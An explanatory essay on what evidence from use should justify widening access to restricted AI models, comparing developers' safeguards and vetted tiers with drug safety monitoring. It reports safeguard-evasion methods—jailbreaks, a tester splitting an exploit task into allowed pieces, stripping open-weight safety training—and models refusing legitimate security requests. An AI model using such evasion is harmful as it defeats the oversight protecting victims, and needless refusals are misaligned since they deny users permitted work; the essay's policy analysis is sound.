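# What evidence from use should justify widening access to a restricted AI model

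## Restricted AI models and the comparison with drug safety

A restricted AI model is available only to users its developer has approved, or only for some tasks. In a prominent example from April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to about fifty organisations but not to the public. A developer may also restrict a single ability, for example by selling a model to everyone but letting only a vetted group use it for hacking.

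These restrictions can change over time. Widening means any change that lets more people use a restricted ability, or allows its use for more kinds of request, while narrowing and withdrawal reduce access. It is hard to know when to make either kind of change. Tests before release can establish much of what a model can do, but only use shows what people will do with it and whether anyone gets hurt, and the evidence from use is patchy.

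Drug regulators have faced a similar problem for decades, and their methods and mistakes are the closest thing AI developers have to a precedent. Regulators approve drugs after trials too small to reveal rare harms, then use reports from doctors, patients and companies to decide whether to change the conditions of sale.

### What a gate can control

A gate here means the set of conditions on access to a restricted ability. It can control who may use the ability, for which tasks, and through which interface. It can also control whether the developer releases the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

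Most readers will think of restrictions as limits on who can use a model and for what tasks. Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners and expected them to use the model for defensive work, such as looking for vulnerabilities in their own systems. One common tool for enforcing limits on tasks is a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks or reroutes those it flags as dangerous. Classifiers make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless request that the classifier blocks, such as an engineer's routine question about her own server. Missed misuse is harmful use that gets past both the classifier and any further monitoring.

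The interface affects how easily someone can misuse a model. Someone who prompts a model directly can rephrase a refused request, split it into innocent-looking pieces, or steer the model one step at a time. The developer could instead build the same model into a product that takes a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with a patch for each. The model may well have written a working attack to check that a flaw was real, but the customer never sees the attack and cannot ask for another.

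Releasing a model's weights is a different decision from widening access to a model the developer hosts. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a developer who hosts a model can monitor or slow its use, revoke access, update the safeguards or retire the model, but can do none of this to a downloaded copy. Users can also remove the safeguards built into a copy. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with public weights, for under $200 of computing. Tests of the original model are therefore weak evidence of how modified versions will behave.

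A developer can widen access by changing any of these settings without changing the rest. It can admit two hundred hospitals on the existing terms. It can lift a block on writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) for existing users, or let those users prompt the model directly where they previously got only finished results. It can even give the weights to one trusted laboratory under contract. But publishing the weights removes every other restriction at once, and the developer cannot undo it later.

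Developers often change several access settings at once. In October 2026 Anthropic launched an expanded programme with three tiers, which offers qualifying security professionals both its most capable models and fewer blocking classifiers. If misuse rose after a change like that, it would be hard to tell whether the new users or the new permissions caused it. Developers therefore have good reason to change one setting at a time where they can.

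### Five kinds of evidence

The evidence that might bear on such a decision falls into five kinds.

| Kind of evidence | Example for a restricted model | Nearest counterpart for a drug | When it first exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Attempts to get past the safeguards | Laboratory studies and clinical trials | Before release |
| Logs of use | Requests, blocks, account closures | Prescription and health records | After release |
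| Reports from users and outsiders | A researcher discloses a weakness in the safeguards | A doctor reports a suspected side effect | After release |
| Events in the world | An intrusion that investigators trace to the model | Hospital admissions and deaths | After release |
| Measured benefits | Flaws that users found and patched | Recoveries in ordinary practice | Mostly after release |

Before release, testers usually check two things. The first is whether they can find a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks. The second is uplift, how much the model adds to a user's ability to do harm beyond the tools that user already has. Developers can and should repeat both tests later, but neither requires real users, whereas evidence from logs, outside reports and events in the world does. Developers can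 gather some evidence of benefits before release. Anthropic's own staff, for example, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview before the company announced it, but these discoveries make people safer only once someone patches the flaws.

"After release" includes release to a restricted group, so a restriction can itself generate evidence, but that evidence concerns the people who have access. A bank's security team has a contract, a named manager and a reputation to lose. Six months without incident among such users provides evidence about false positives and benefits, since those users are doing the legitimate work that the safeguards may obstruct. It provides much weaker evidence about how anonymous subscribers would behave.

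Decisions about access should also draw on evidence other than observed harm. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend systems for reporting harm from AI after deployment, because no safety policy prevents every bad outcome. They also want policymakers to use modelling, simulation and adversarial testing. Both recommendations seem right. Waiting to observe a harm as severe as an attack on a power grid would mean acting too late.

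### Why regulators keep watching drugs after approval

A clinical trial is a poor instrument for finding rare harms, and the reason is arithmetic. Take a side effect that strikes 1 person in 10,000, and a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people. Each of them has a 0.9999 chance of escaping the side effect. The chance that all 3,000 escape it is 0.9999 raised to the power of 3,000, or about 74%. So the trial has about a 26% chance of showing even one case:

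1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.26

To raise that chance to 95%, the trial would need about 30,000 people.

New medicines are often approved after fewer than 3,000 people have taken them. In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) counted the people who had taken each of 498 new medicines before the European Union approved it between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. By the same formula, the chance of seeing at least one case of the 1-in-10,000 harm falls to about 16% for the ordinary median and 3% for the orphan median.

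A single case also doesn't show that the drug caused it. People have heart attacks and strokes anyway, so a trial must detect an excess over the usual rate. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) calculates how many people that takes. If an illness normally strikes 1 person in 5,000 and a drug doubles the risk, a trial needs roughly 118,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the drug multiplies the risk tenfold, the trial needs about 5,300 per arm. The paper's real example is rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug. Heart attacks occurred in about 36 of every 10,000 patients in the comparison groups, and a pooled analysis of trials found the odds about 43% higher among people who took the drug. A single trial would have needed around 60,000 participants to confirm that. Companies choose the size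 of their trials mainly to show that a drug works, which usually takes far fewer people.

Trials can also be too short to reveal a harm. Bouwman and colleagues describe Picato, a gel for a skin condition, which the EU approved in 2012. During development, 1,165 patients used it for three days at most, and no trial of that length could have revealed a cancer risk. The gel left the market in 2020 after evidence linked it to a higher incidence of skin cancer. Enrolling more patients would not have helped much, because the trials needed to last years longer.

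### Reports, signals and restricted distribution

Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drugs in use, developed to fill this gap. It relies mainly on spontaneous reports, which are unsolicited reports of suspected harm from patients, doctors, companies or bystanders. The reporter does not have to prove that the drug caused the harm. The system is cheap because nobody has to search for these events, but for the same reason many events go unreported.

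Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964 after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects. MHRA's *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum*, a 2014 release from the UK medicines regulator, describes the scheme as an early warning system. The scheme now also covers medical devices, and MHRA's *About the Yellow Card scheme* lists software and artificial intelligence among them, so a form of spontaneous reporting already exists for some AI used in medicine.

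On March 11, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved its adverse-event reports on drugs into a new platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). Older literature refers to its predecessor, FAERS. Before the change, the FDA processed about 6 million reports a year across seven databases, for products from drugs to cosmetics. It now publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly, but *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*, a news article from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota, noted that it was unclear how anyone would check the incoming reports for credibility.

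The same platform displays data from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention manage jointly. Anyone can file a report with VAERS. Its managers look for unusual patterns that deserve a proper study, and they say they did not design the system to establish whether a vaccine caused a health problem.

Such a pattern may amount to a signal, which is information suggesting a new or changed link between a product and a harm, strong enough to investigate but short of proof. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) illustrates how much sifting it takes to find one. EudraVigilance, the EU's database, received 1,765,581 reports in 2025, concerning about 1.13 million individual cases. Agency staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals. The EU's drug-safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals,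 some of which national regulators had raised. Of those 60, 26 led to new product information, 12 needed only routine monitoring, one went to a formal EU-wide review, and 21 were still open at the end of the year.

A safety signal, then, usually leads to a better warning, and withdrawal is rare. In Bouwman and colleagues' sample, 42 of the 498 medicines left the market, but only Picato was withdrawn for safety reasons. The companies behind the other 41 cited commercial reasons. Bouwman and colleagues conclude that the plans for managing risk after approval have been adequate. That may be true, but a system that missed harms would also have few safety withdrawals.

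According to Duijnhoven and colleagues, spontaneous reports work for rare reactions but fail for common illnesses that take a long time to appear. A doctor will suspect a new drug if a patient's skin blisters a week after it was prescribed, but probably won't suspect a drug when a 65-year-old diabetic has a heart attack. Similarly, with AI, people are likely to ask how an attacker managed a strange new kind of attack, but not to ask about one more fraudulent email.

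Regulators set up restricted distribution programmes for drugs that are too useful to ban but too dangerous to sell on ordinary terms. In the US, such a programme is often a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, or REMS. FDA's *What's in a REMS?* sets out the conditions the agency can impose. Prescribers may have to take training and enrol. A pharmacy may have to check for a negative pregnancy test before it dispenses a drug that causes birth defects. Some drugs may be given only in hospitals or similar settings, and some patients must join a registry that follows them during treatment and sometimes afterwards.

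Restricting access to a drug resembles restricting access to an AI model, down to the vetting of users. Spontaneous reports record cases of harm but don't count the people who took the drug without trouble. A registry that enrols every patient supplies that count, and a developer's log of accounts and sessions supplies the equivalent for an AI model. Both measure exposure, the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, which is needed to turn a number of incidents into a rate.

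### Where the comparison is weak

Unlike drugs, people who misuse a model try to evade detection, and they learn from each other. The 26% figure assumes that a harm strikes people independently and at a steady rate, which is reasonable for a side effect but not for misuse, because one widely shared jailbreak can raise the rate overnight. A drop in the misuse found in a developer's logs is also harder to interpret than a drop in doctors' reports of a drug reaction, which could plausibly mean that fewer patients are having it. The misusers may have learned to make their activity look ordinary.

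A drug's molecule is the same after ten years on the market, so evidence about it accumulates, but a restricted AI model can change within months. Anthropic's programme began with Mythos Preview in April 2026 and by October included Claude Mythos 5.1, and a developer can also retrain its classifiers without changing the model's name. Evidence about the April model applies to the October one only to the extent that the two behave alike, and someone has to make that case after each change.

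Drug reporting also relies on the injured person knowing the likely cause of the injury, which a victim of AI misuse often doesn't. Harm from a drug usually falls on the person who took it, who knows what they took, wants help, and has a doctor to tell. If someone uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital may notice the damage but often won't know that a model was involved, and the attacker has every reason to keep quiet.

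A drug also has an approved use, so its maker knows roughly which patients and organs to monitor. General-purpose models have no such clearly defined use. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, judge that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Developers have one large advantage over drug regulators, who have never observed every dose taken. A company that hosts its own model can record every request and cut off a user within minutes.

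People who agree on all of this can still disagree about what should justify widening access. Some would widen it when the safeguards around a model pass their tests. Others would keep a restriction only if its defenders can show that it prevents harm. Still others would take the judgment away from developers and give it to outsiders, as the law already does with drug companies.

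## The view that access should widen when safeguards pass their tests

Most developers act on this view. They give a powerful model to a small group, build safeguards around it, pay people to attack the safeguards, and open the model to everyone once the attacks mostly fail. Afterwards they use what they learn from ordinary customers to correct the safeguards.

### Two early precedents

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs of English. It published only the smallest version because it worried that people would use larger ones to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released two larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. In its November announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. People ran GPT-2 on their own computers, so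 OpenAI had no logs of what they did with it.

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It kept the weights and let developers use the model only through its own servers, after they had waited on a list. In November 2021 it dropped the waitlist and attributed the change to its progress on safeguards, which by then included a content filter and rules on what customers could build. In 2019, by contrast, it had cited the absence of observed harm. AI developers in 2026 have mostly pointed to their safeguards.

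### Why developers test first and learn later

Only public access can show whether the public would abuse a model with strong hacking skills, so a developer that required this evidence before opening the model would never open it. The first step has to be justified by other evidence, such as tests by paid attackers, who are a reasonable stand-in for criminals. An hour of a paid attacker's work may even test the safeguards harder than an hour of public use, because the attacker spends all of it trying to break them and most customers never try.

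Waiting also has risks. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other developers would have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would need the strongest tools to prepare. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) had similarly forecast in February that several companies would soon offer models with strong hacking skills, some of them with public weights. If these forecasts are right, a restriction protects people only while the developer keeps its lead, and defenders should spend that time using the model.

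The argument also relies on missed attacks doing more harm than wrongly blocked requests. An engineer whose harmless request is blocked loses a few minutes or gets an answer from a weaker model, whereas a hospital may lose its computers if the classifier misses an attack. A sensible developer therefore starts by blocking too much and loosens the restrictions as it learns. Because it hosts the model, it can quickly tighten them again if it has misjudged. Users who complain about the blocks may be making the wrong comparison. The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the practical alternative to a strong model that hands about 5% of queries to a weaker one is to use the weaker one all the time.

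### From fifty organisations to the public

Anthropic's record in 2026 is the fullest example of this approach. In April, the company gave Claude Mythos Preview to about fifty organisations so that defenders could find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. It restated this reason in August in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Anthropic based the April decision on tests of what the model could do.

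On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It said the first partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws, and that the new ones included providers of power, water and healthcare, sectors the first group had not covered well. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. These are reasons to want the expansion. On safety, Anthropic required each new partner to meet its security requirements. It said general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet built and, as far as it knew, no other developer had either.

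Seven days later it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but its classifiers hand requests they flag about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic now judged its safeguards "robust enough for a general release" and published several test results:

- Outsiders in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for the weaknesses they find, spent over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak.
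- An outside partner sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none.
- The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

The British result deserves the most weight. A thousand hours is about six months' work for one person, and criminals with money at stake can collectively spend far more, so partial progress in a brief test suggests that someone would eventually break the safeguards. Anthropic itself thought that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and it aimed to make any that remained so slow and costly that it could step in before anyone used them at scale. SC Media quoted the model's system card, the developer's report on its tests, as saying that breaking the safeguards was extremely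 difficult but not impossible.

A week earlier, Anthropic had said such safeguards were not yet developed, and it didn't explain what had changed. It had been working on them for months, so it may have finished them that week, but an outsider can't tell without a standard published beforehand.

### The safety margin

Fable 5 blocked many requests that Anthropic knew were probably harmless. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes and calls two of them dual use, meaning they are useful to both attackers and defenders.

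| Class | Examples | What Anthropic intended for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised trial attacks), writing exploits | Block until it can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
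| Benign | Debugging, patching known flaws | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that a developer blocks anyway. A classifier cannot place every request exactly, so if the developer draws its line right at the edge of the dangerous region, small errors let dangerous requests through. Drawing the line further back means the same errors let through probably harmless requests instead, such as a scan of a public website. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch.

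The margin also protects against weak jailbreaks, which unlock only requests within the margin and nothing more harmful. Anthropic put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this group, including one from Amazon researchers that preceded the model's temporary withdrawal. The researchers used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then found that weaker models could do the same. It still widened the margin by training a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

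At launch, the safety margin covered nearly all of biology. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, called the company "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected blocks on harmless requests to decline. On August 7, Anthropic announced that in its testing a new classifier had cut biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model takes over, by about 85%.

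Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company revised the model's biology classifier. Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate blocked content from allowed content, to describe harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Staff then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research. After the change, people could ask Fable 5 about lab results or symptoms, while questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 before perfecting the classifier because it estimated that waiting would delay the model by weeks or months for everybody, including the many users with no interest in biology.

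That is a good argument for starting with a wide margin. The 85% figure is weaker support for shrinking it, because either a better classifier or a laxer one could cut fallbacks by that much. A better classifier distinguishes a question about a blood test from one about growing a pathogen and lets only the blood test question through, while a laxer classifier lets both through. To tell which had happened, an outsider would need to know how many harmful requests were caught before and after the change. Anthropic described this only with the word "generally" and gave no number.

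The other headline figure has a similar limit. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes requests that Anthropic meant to block, so it is not a false-positive rate. It is also weak evidence about misuse. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 session in 10,000 is malicious. A million sessions would then include 100 malicious ones. At a 5% rate, about 50,000 sessions would trigger the safeguards, and at least 99.8% of those would involve people with no bad intent. Even if the rate halved or doubled, that would not show whether the malicious users got what they wanted.

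### Finished results, source code and vetted users

Anthropic next changed the interface. On August 21 it began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a business customer's code and suggests patches, and it started working with other security companies to build the model into their products. Anthropic reasoned that users who receive only finished results pose much less risk. A person must also review and approve each patch before it takes effect. The argument is sensible, though it rests on the product's design rather than on measurements. Its weakness is that it depends partly on customers scanning only code they own, as Anthropic intends, because a list of flaws in somebody else's code would also help an attacker.

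With the release of Fable 5.1 on September 1, Anthropic began letting everyone use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It already allowed this with the weaker Claude Opus 5. Anthropic kept the block on searching compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship programs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) justifies the distinction by saying that defenders usually have the source code, while searching binaries is more commonly an attacker's technique.

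Anthropic also drew on records of real use for this release. It sampled sessions in which people were looking for vulnerabilities, had a language model grade them, and found that Fable 5.1 blocked fewer of the defensive ones than Fable 5. It then sampled a broader mix of security-related sessions from two older models and picked out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of those than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. Anthropic accepted the remaining blocks because the new model was better at hacking and, in its view, needed a wider safety margin. This is the developers' method at its best, since Anthropic narrowed some blocks based on evidence from use and kept others based on capability tests.

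On October 6 Anthropic turned to the users. Its publicly available models block most security work, it explained in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), because the skills that find and fix a flaw can also exploit it, yet defenders need the best tools. It therefore offered vetted users fewer blocks in three tiers, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

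- Defense Access covers work such as incident response and checking reported flaws. Individuals can apply, and the tier has no default limit on users.
- Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and exploit writing, for organisations only and for up to 75 approved users.
- Specialized Access covers authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and bank transfer networks, for up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government.

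An applicant for the Red Team tier must produce evidence such as staff certifications, redacted test reports or a record of reported flaws. This evidence about the applicant helps to establish that it is a real security firm, but doesn't rule out that one of its 75 users will misuse the model or lose control of an account. Anthropic addresses that risk by requiring controls such as background checks and by reserving the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. In an earlier version of the rules, Anthropic also expected vetting to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake.

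In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced one underlying model in two forms: Fable 5.2, whose safeguards allowed Anthropic to offer it to everyone, and Mythos 5.2, for organisations that pass verification. Both forms were released at the same time, whereas in spring the public release of a Mythos-class model had come about two months after the restricted one. Evidence from public use of Fable 5.2 could not have informed the decision to release it, so Anthropic had to rely on what it had learned from earlier models and on its tests of the new one.

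### OpenAI and the identity of the user

OpenAI started vetting users earlier and relied on vetting more. In February it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot programme that gives people who verify their identity more freedom to use its models for security work. OpenAI said that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from an owner who wants to patch the code or a thief who has stolen it. Blocking such requests had long hindered honest work. OpenAI promised to adjust the programme based on what it learned from early participants.

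On April 14, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant with fewer restrictions for users who pass the highest level of verification. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that some partners had complained that earlier models refused legitimate security questions. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic was limiting Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be picking winners and losers in cybersecurity. OpenAI took a similar approach in biology with GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model for approved organisations.

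OpenAI's programme now has two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks, and it seems to loosen restrictions as models age. According to OpenAI, Blue users get fewer refusals from older models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but on the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra, they face the same restrictions as ordinary customers, and only Red users get fewer refusals. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, needs separate approval even within Red. This pattern would make sense if OpenAI relaxes a model's restrictions after watching it in use, or after competitors catch up. OpenAI lists what it considers in an applicant, including identity, intended use and ability to strengthen security for others, but doesn't list what would lead it to extend a model's looser restrictions from Red users to Blue users.

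### What the published reasons rest on

The table sorts the reasons for these decisions by the five kinds of evidence. Reasons that are forecasts or arguments about design fit none of the five, so they have their own column.

| Decision in 2026 | Kind of evidence offered | Other reasons offered |
|---|---|---|
| February: OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Tests before release (of capability) | Rival models are coming; honest and criminal requests look alike |
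| April: Mythos Preview for about 50 organisations | Tests before release (of capability) | Defenders need a head start |
| April: GPT-5.4-Cyber | Reports from users (too many refusals) | Identity checks and monitoring |
| June 2: about 150 more organisations | Measured benefits | Importance of the partners' software; rival models are coming |
| June 9: Fable 5 for everyone | Tests before release (of safeguards); logs of use (share of sessions that fall back) | Blocked users still get a capable model |
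| August 7: fewer biology blocks | Tests of the new classifier; comments from experts | Blocks frustrate legitimate users |
| August 21: Mythos 5 inside products | None | Users see only finished results |
| September 1: vulnerability finding in Fable 5.1 | Tests before release (of safeguards); logs of use (blocks on defensive work) | Source code favours defenders |
| October 6: three vetted tiers | Measured benefits | Vetting; defenders need the best tools |
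| November 9: Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Tests before release (implied by the claim of strong safeguards) | Vetting for Mythos |
| Latest OpenAI tiers | None | Suitability of the applicant |

The evidence of benefits for the October entry comes from a Reuters report in Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), which gives counts of the flaws that Anthropic's partners had found. The table includes no events in the world, and it includes logs and user reports only as evidence about blocked or refused requests. Developers have therefore learned a good deal from use about the drawbacks of their restrictions and what the models are good for, but their case that widening access is safe has rested on tests, vetting and argument.

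None of Anthropic's announcements from June 2 to September 1 gives a rate of missed misuse in actual use, and neither do OpenAI's February announcement and current access rules. The closest figure is in Anthropic's system card, which reports recall, the share of harmful examples that a classifier flags. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of the scale on a test set of prohibited and high-risk security requests. This figure is useful, and the August announcement on biology had no equivalent. But it measures performance on examples that Anthropic had already collected or invented, not on attacks that nobody at Anthropic has thought of, which matter most.

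The same documents contain no preset threshold for widening access. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, it said general release would require safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably, but it attached no number to that condition. It does have thresholds for capability. In its framework for cyber risk, a Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack techniques, and a Tier 2 model can run whole operations by itself and develop new methods of attack. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but added protections because it saw the model getting closer to Tier 2. These tiers help Anthropic decide when a model needs more protection, but not when the protection is good enough.

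Anthropic has also drafted a five-level scale for jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It scores each technique by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easy it is to find and to turn into a working attack. A developer could use the scale to set a threshold, for instance by committing to widen access only if a fixed amount of outside testing produced nothing above level 2. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak when it launched Fable 5.1, but it had not said beforehand that this would be the test. Drug companies normally have to name a trial's main outcome before it starts, because otherwise they could pick whichever result came out well, and a developer that chooses its standard after seeing the results could do the same.

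### Blocks are easy to count, misses are not

A sceptic can accept everything so far and still distrust the last step of the developers' method, correction from use, because missed misuse is harder to find than mistaken blocks. Blocked requests are logged, so staff can read a sample of a thousand and estimate how many were harmless. Missed misuse is among the requests that the classifier allowed, which are far more numerous. If 1 allowed session in 100,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no harmful sessions. Even if the sample includes one, the reader may not recognise it. Customers also complain when a safeguard blocks them, but people who misuse the model don't report that it failed to stop them.

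So correction from use may mostly loosen safeguards. Each round of study finds harmless requests that could be released from the margin, and much less often a reason to put any back. The August and September changes give this worry some support, since both loosened blocks because of false positives. But Anthropic also tightened a classifier in June after outsiders reported a weakness, and it kept a wider margin on Fable 5.1 than on the less capable Opus 5.

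Developers reply that they don't depend on any single safeguard. Anthropic trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, runs classifiers on top, and searches past use for patterns of abuse. If each of these three layers missed 10% of attacks, and they failed independently, only 0.1% of attacks would get past all three. That independence is doubtful, because an attacker who disguises a request well enough to get it past the classifier has probably got it past the model too, and perhaps past the analyst who later reads the log. If the same disguises work equally well against every layer, three layers stop few more attacks than one.

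The second part of the reply is outside testing, and one result on Fable 5.1 shows both its value and the sceptic's point. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs, a testing company, made over 6,500 requests over about 74 hours, trying to reproduce exploits for publicly known flaws. Its testers never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. But in ten sessions they hid their goal and split the task into pieces that Anthropic's policy allows, such as a fix and a test for the fix. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, each time with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Because every piece was allowed, a count of forbidden requests that the classifier missed would have been zero.

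Anthropic responded that it expects weaker models to produce comparable results unaided. If so, Fable 5.1 gave the testers no uplift, and the breaks hardly matter. But Anthropic could have tested this expectation by giving the weaker model the same tasks alone. Other testers had less success. The company 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing anyone could turn into a weapon. An automated attacker built by Gray Swan, another testing firm, extracted useful information on 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use queries.

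Government testers have a longer record. American and British institutes tested successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers on earlier models, and Anthropic reported that the institutes found a range of vulnerabilities both before and after deployment. Outside testers evidently find flaws that a company misses, which is a reason to trust safeguards more once outsiders have tried to break them. The vulnerabilities found after deployment are also a reason to keep testing safeguards that have passed a first round.

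The last part of the reply is monitoring. Anthropic keeps data from its most capable models for a limited time so that it can look for attacks spread across many requests, which classifiers would miss when checking each request separately. Only monitoring could reveal misuse that the classifiers let through, and developers could publish more of what they find. The number of allowed sessions that later review found harmful would give a minimum for missed misuse. Developers could also report each reduction in blocks alongside the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that the old and new classifiers each caught. Anthropic came close to this for cybersecurity in September, and the same numbers for biology would have made its 85% figure much easier to interpret.

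## The view that a restriction must show it prevents harm

Developers treat a restriction as the safe default and ask what evidence would justify lifting it. Some critics think developers should instead have to show that a restriction prevents harm if they want to keep it. They argue that if attackers can get a similar ability elsewhere, the restriction mainly delays defenders and researchers.

David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, argued along these lines in spring 2026. He said in The Tribune's *AI is changing cyber offense and defense* that models discover flaws and don't create them: "The bugs are already in the code." He wanted defenders to get the models quickly, before attackers did, because China and others were catching up. He thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber might be the first such model defenders would get to use because, unlike Mythos, it didn't seem short of computing capacity.

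Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, an essay on AI policy, presents that remark as praise for OpenAI's broad release of GPT-5.5. But OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.5-Cyber too. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that OpenAI offered it only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure and still blocked tasks such as stealing credentials. Sacks's example therefore supports giving defenders more capacity, but it is weak evidence against vetting them. Hyperdimensional also cites Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, who said the problem was "cyber" and not "Mythos", because other developers' models would soon have the same skills.

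Meta makes a related case for publishing the weights of its Llama models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes this case as commercial as much as safety-driven, since businesses want lower costs, control over their own data and freedom from a single supplier. Commey thinks the security part still needs evidence, because extra users add protection only if they use the model defensively.

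In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) instead place the burden of proof on those who want to release a model. They argue that developers should publish the weights of advanced models only with credible evidence that the risks can be controlled, and they warn against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety. That is the right default for weights, because nobody can recall them once they are published. The critics have a better case when the developer hosts the model and can restore the restriction after a mistake.

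### Marginal risk

To say how much harm a gate prevents, both sides need the idea of marginal risk. This is the harm that occurs when people have access to a model, minus the harm that would occur if they lacked access but could still use everything else:

marginal risk = harm with access − harm without access

Suppose criminals break into 100 hospitals a year with existing tools. A developer opens its model to the public, and the number rises to 104. Investigators find that attackers used the model in 30 of the 104 break-ins. The marginal harm is 4 break-ins, because the other 26 would have happened anyway with other tools.

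A developer could at best find the 30 in its logs. Estimating the 4 requires working out what the attackers would have done without the model. Drug companies can answer the equivalent question by including a comparison group in a trial, but nobody can randomly assign criminals to use a model or not. Developers can ask volunteers to attempt an attack on a test system with and without the model. This measures how much the model helps in the laboratory, but not how many people would use that help.

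The benefits of a restricted model should also be measured against what public models can do. If a bank uses a restricted model to find a flaw and then patches it, the patch counts as a benefit of access only if the bank would have missed the flaw with a public model. This weakens the critics' argument that restrictions delay defenders, because if everyone has good substitutes, a restriction barely delays defenders or attackers. Their argument works only if attackers get substitutes sooner than defenders do.

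### Who a restriction delays

Commey gives a reason to think they might. A state agency or a rich criminal group can steal a model's weights, buy access through a middleman, or train a copy on a hosted model's answers. Defenders with few resources often can't do any of these. Commey models the consequences mathematically for three groups: sophisticated attackers, who can pursue substitutes; opportunistic attackers, who appear mainly when access is easy; and defenders spread across many organisations.

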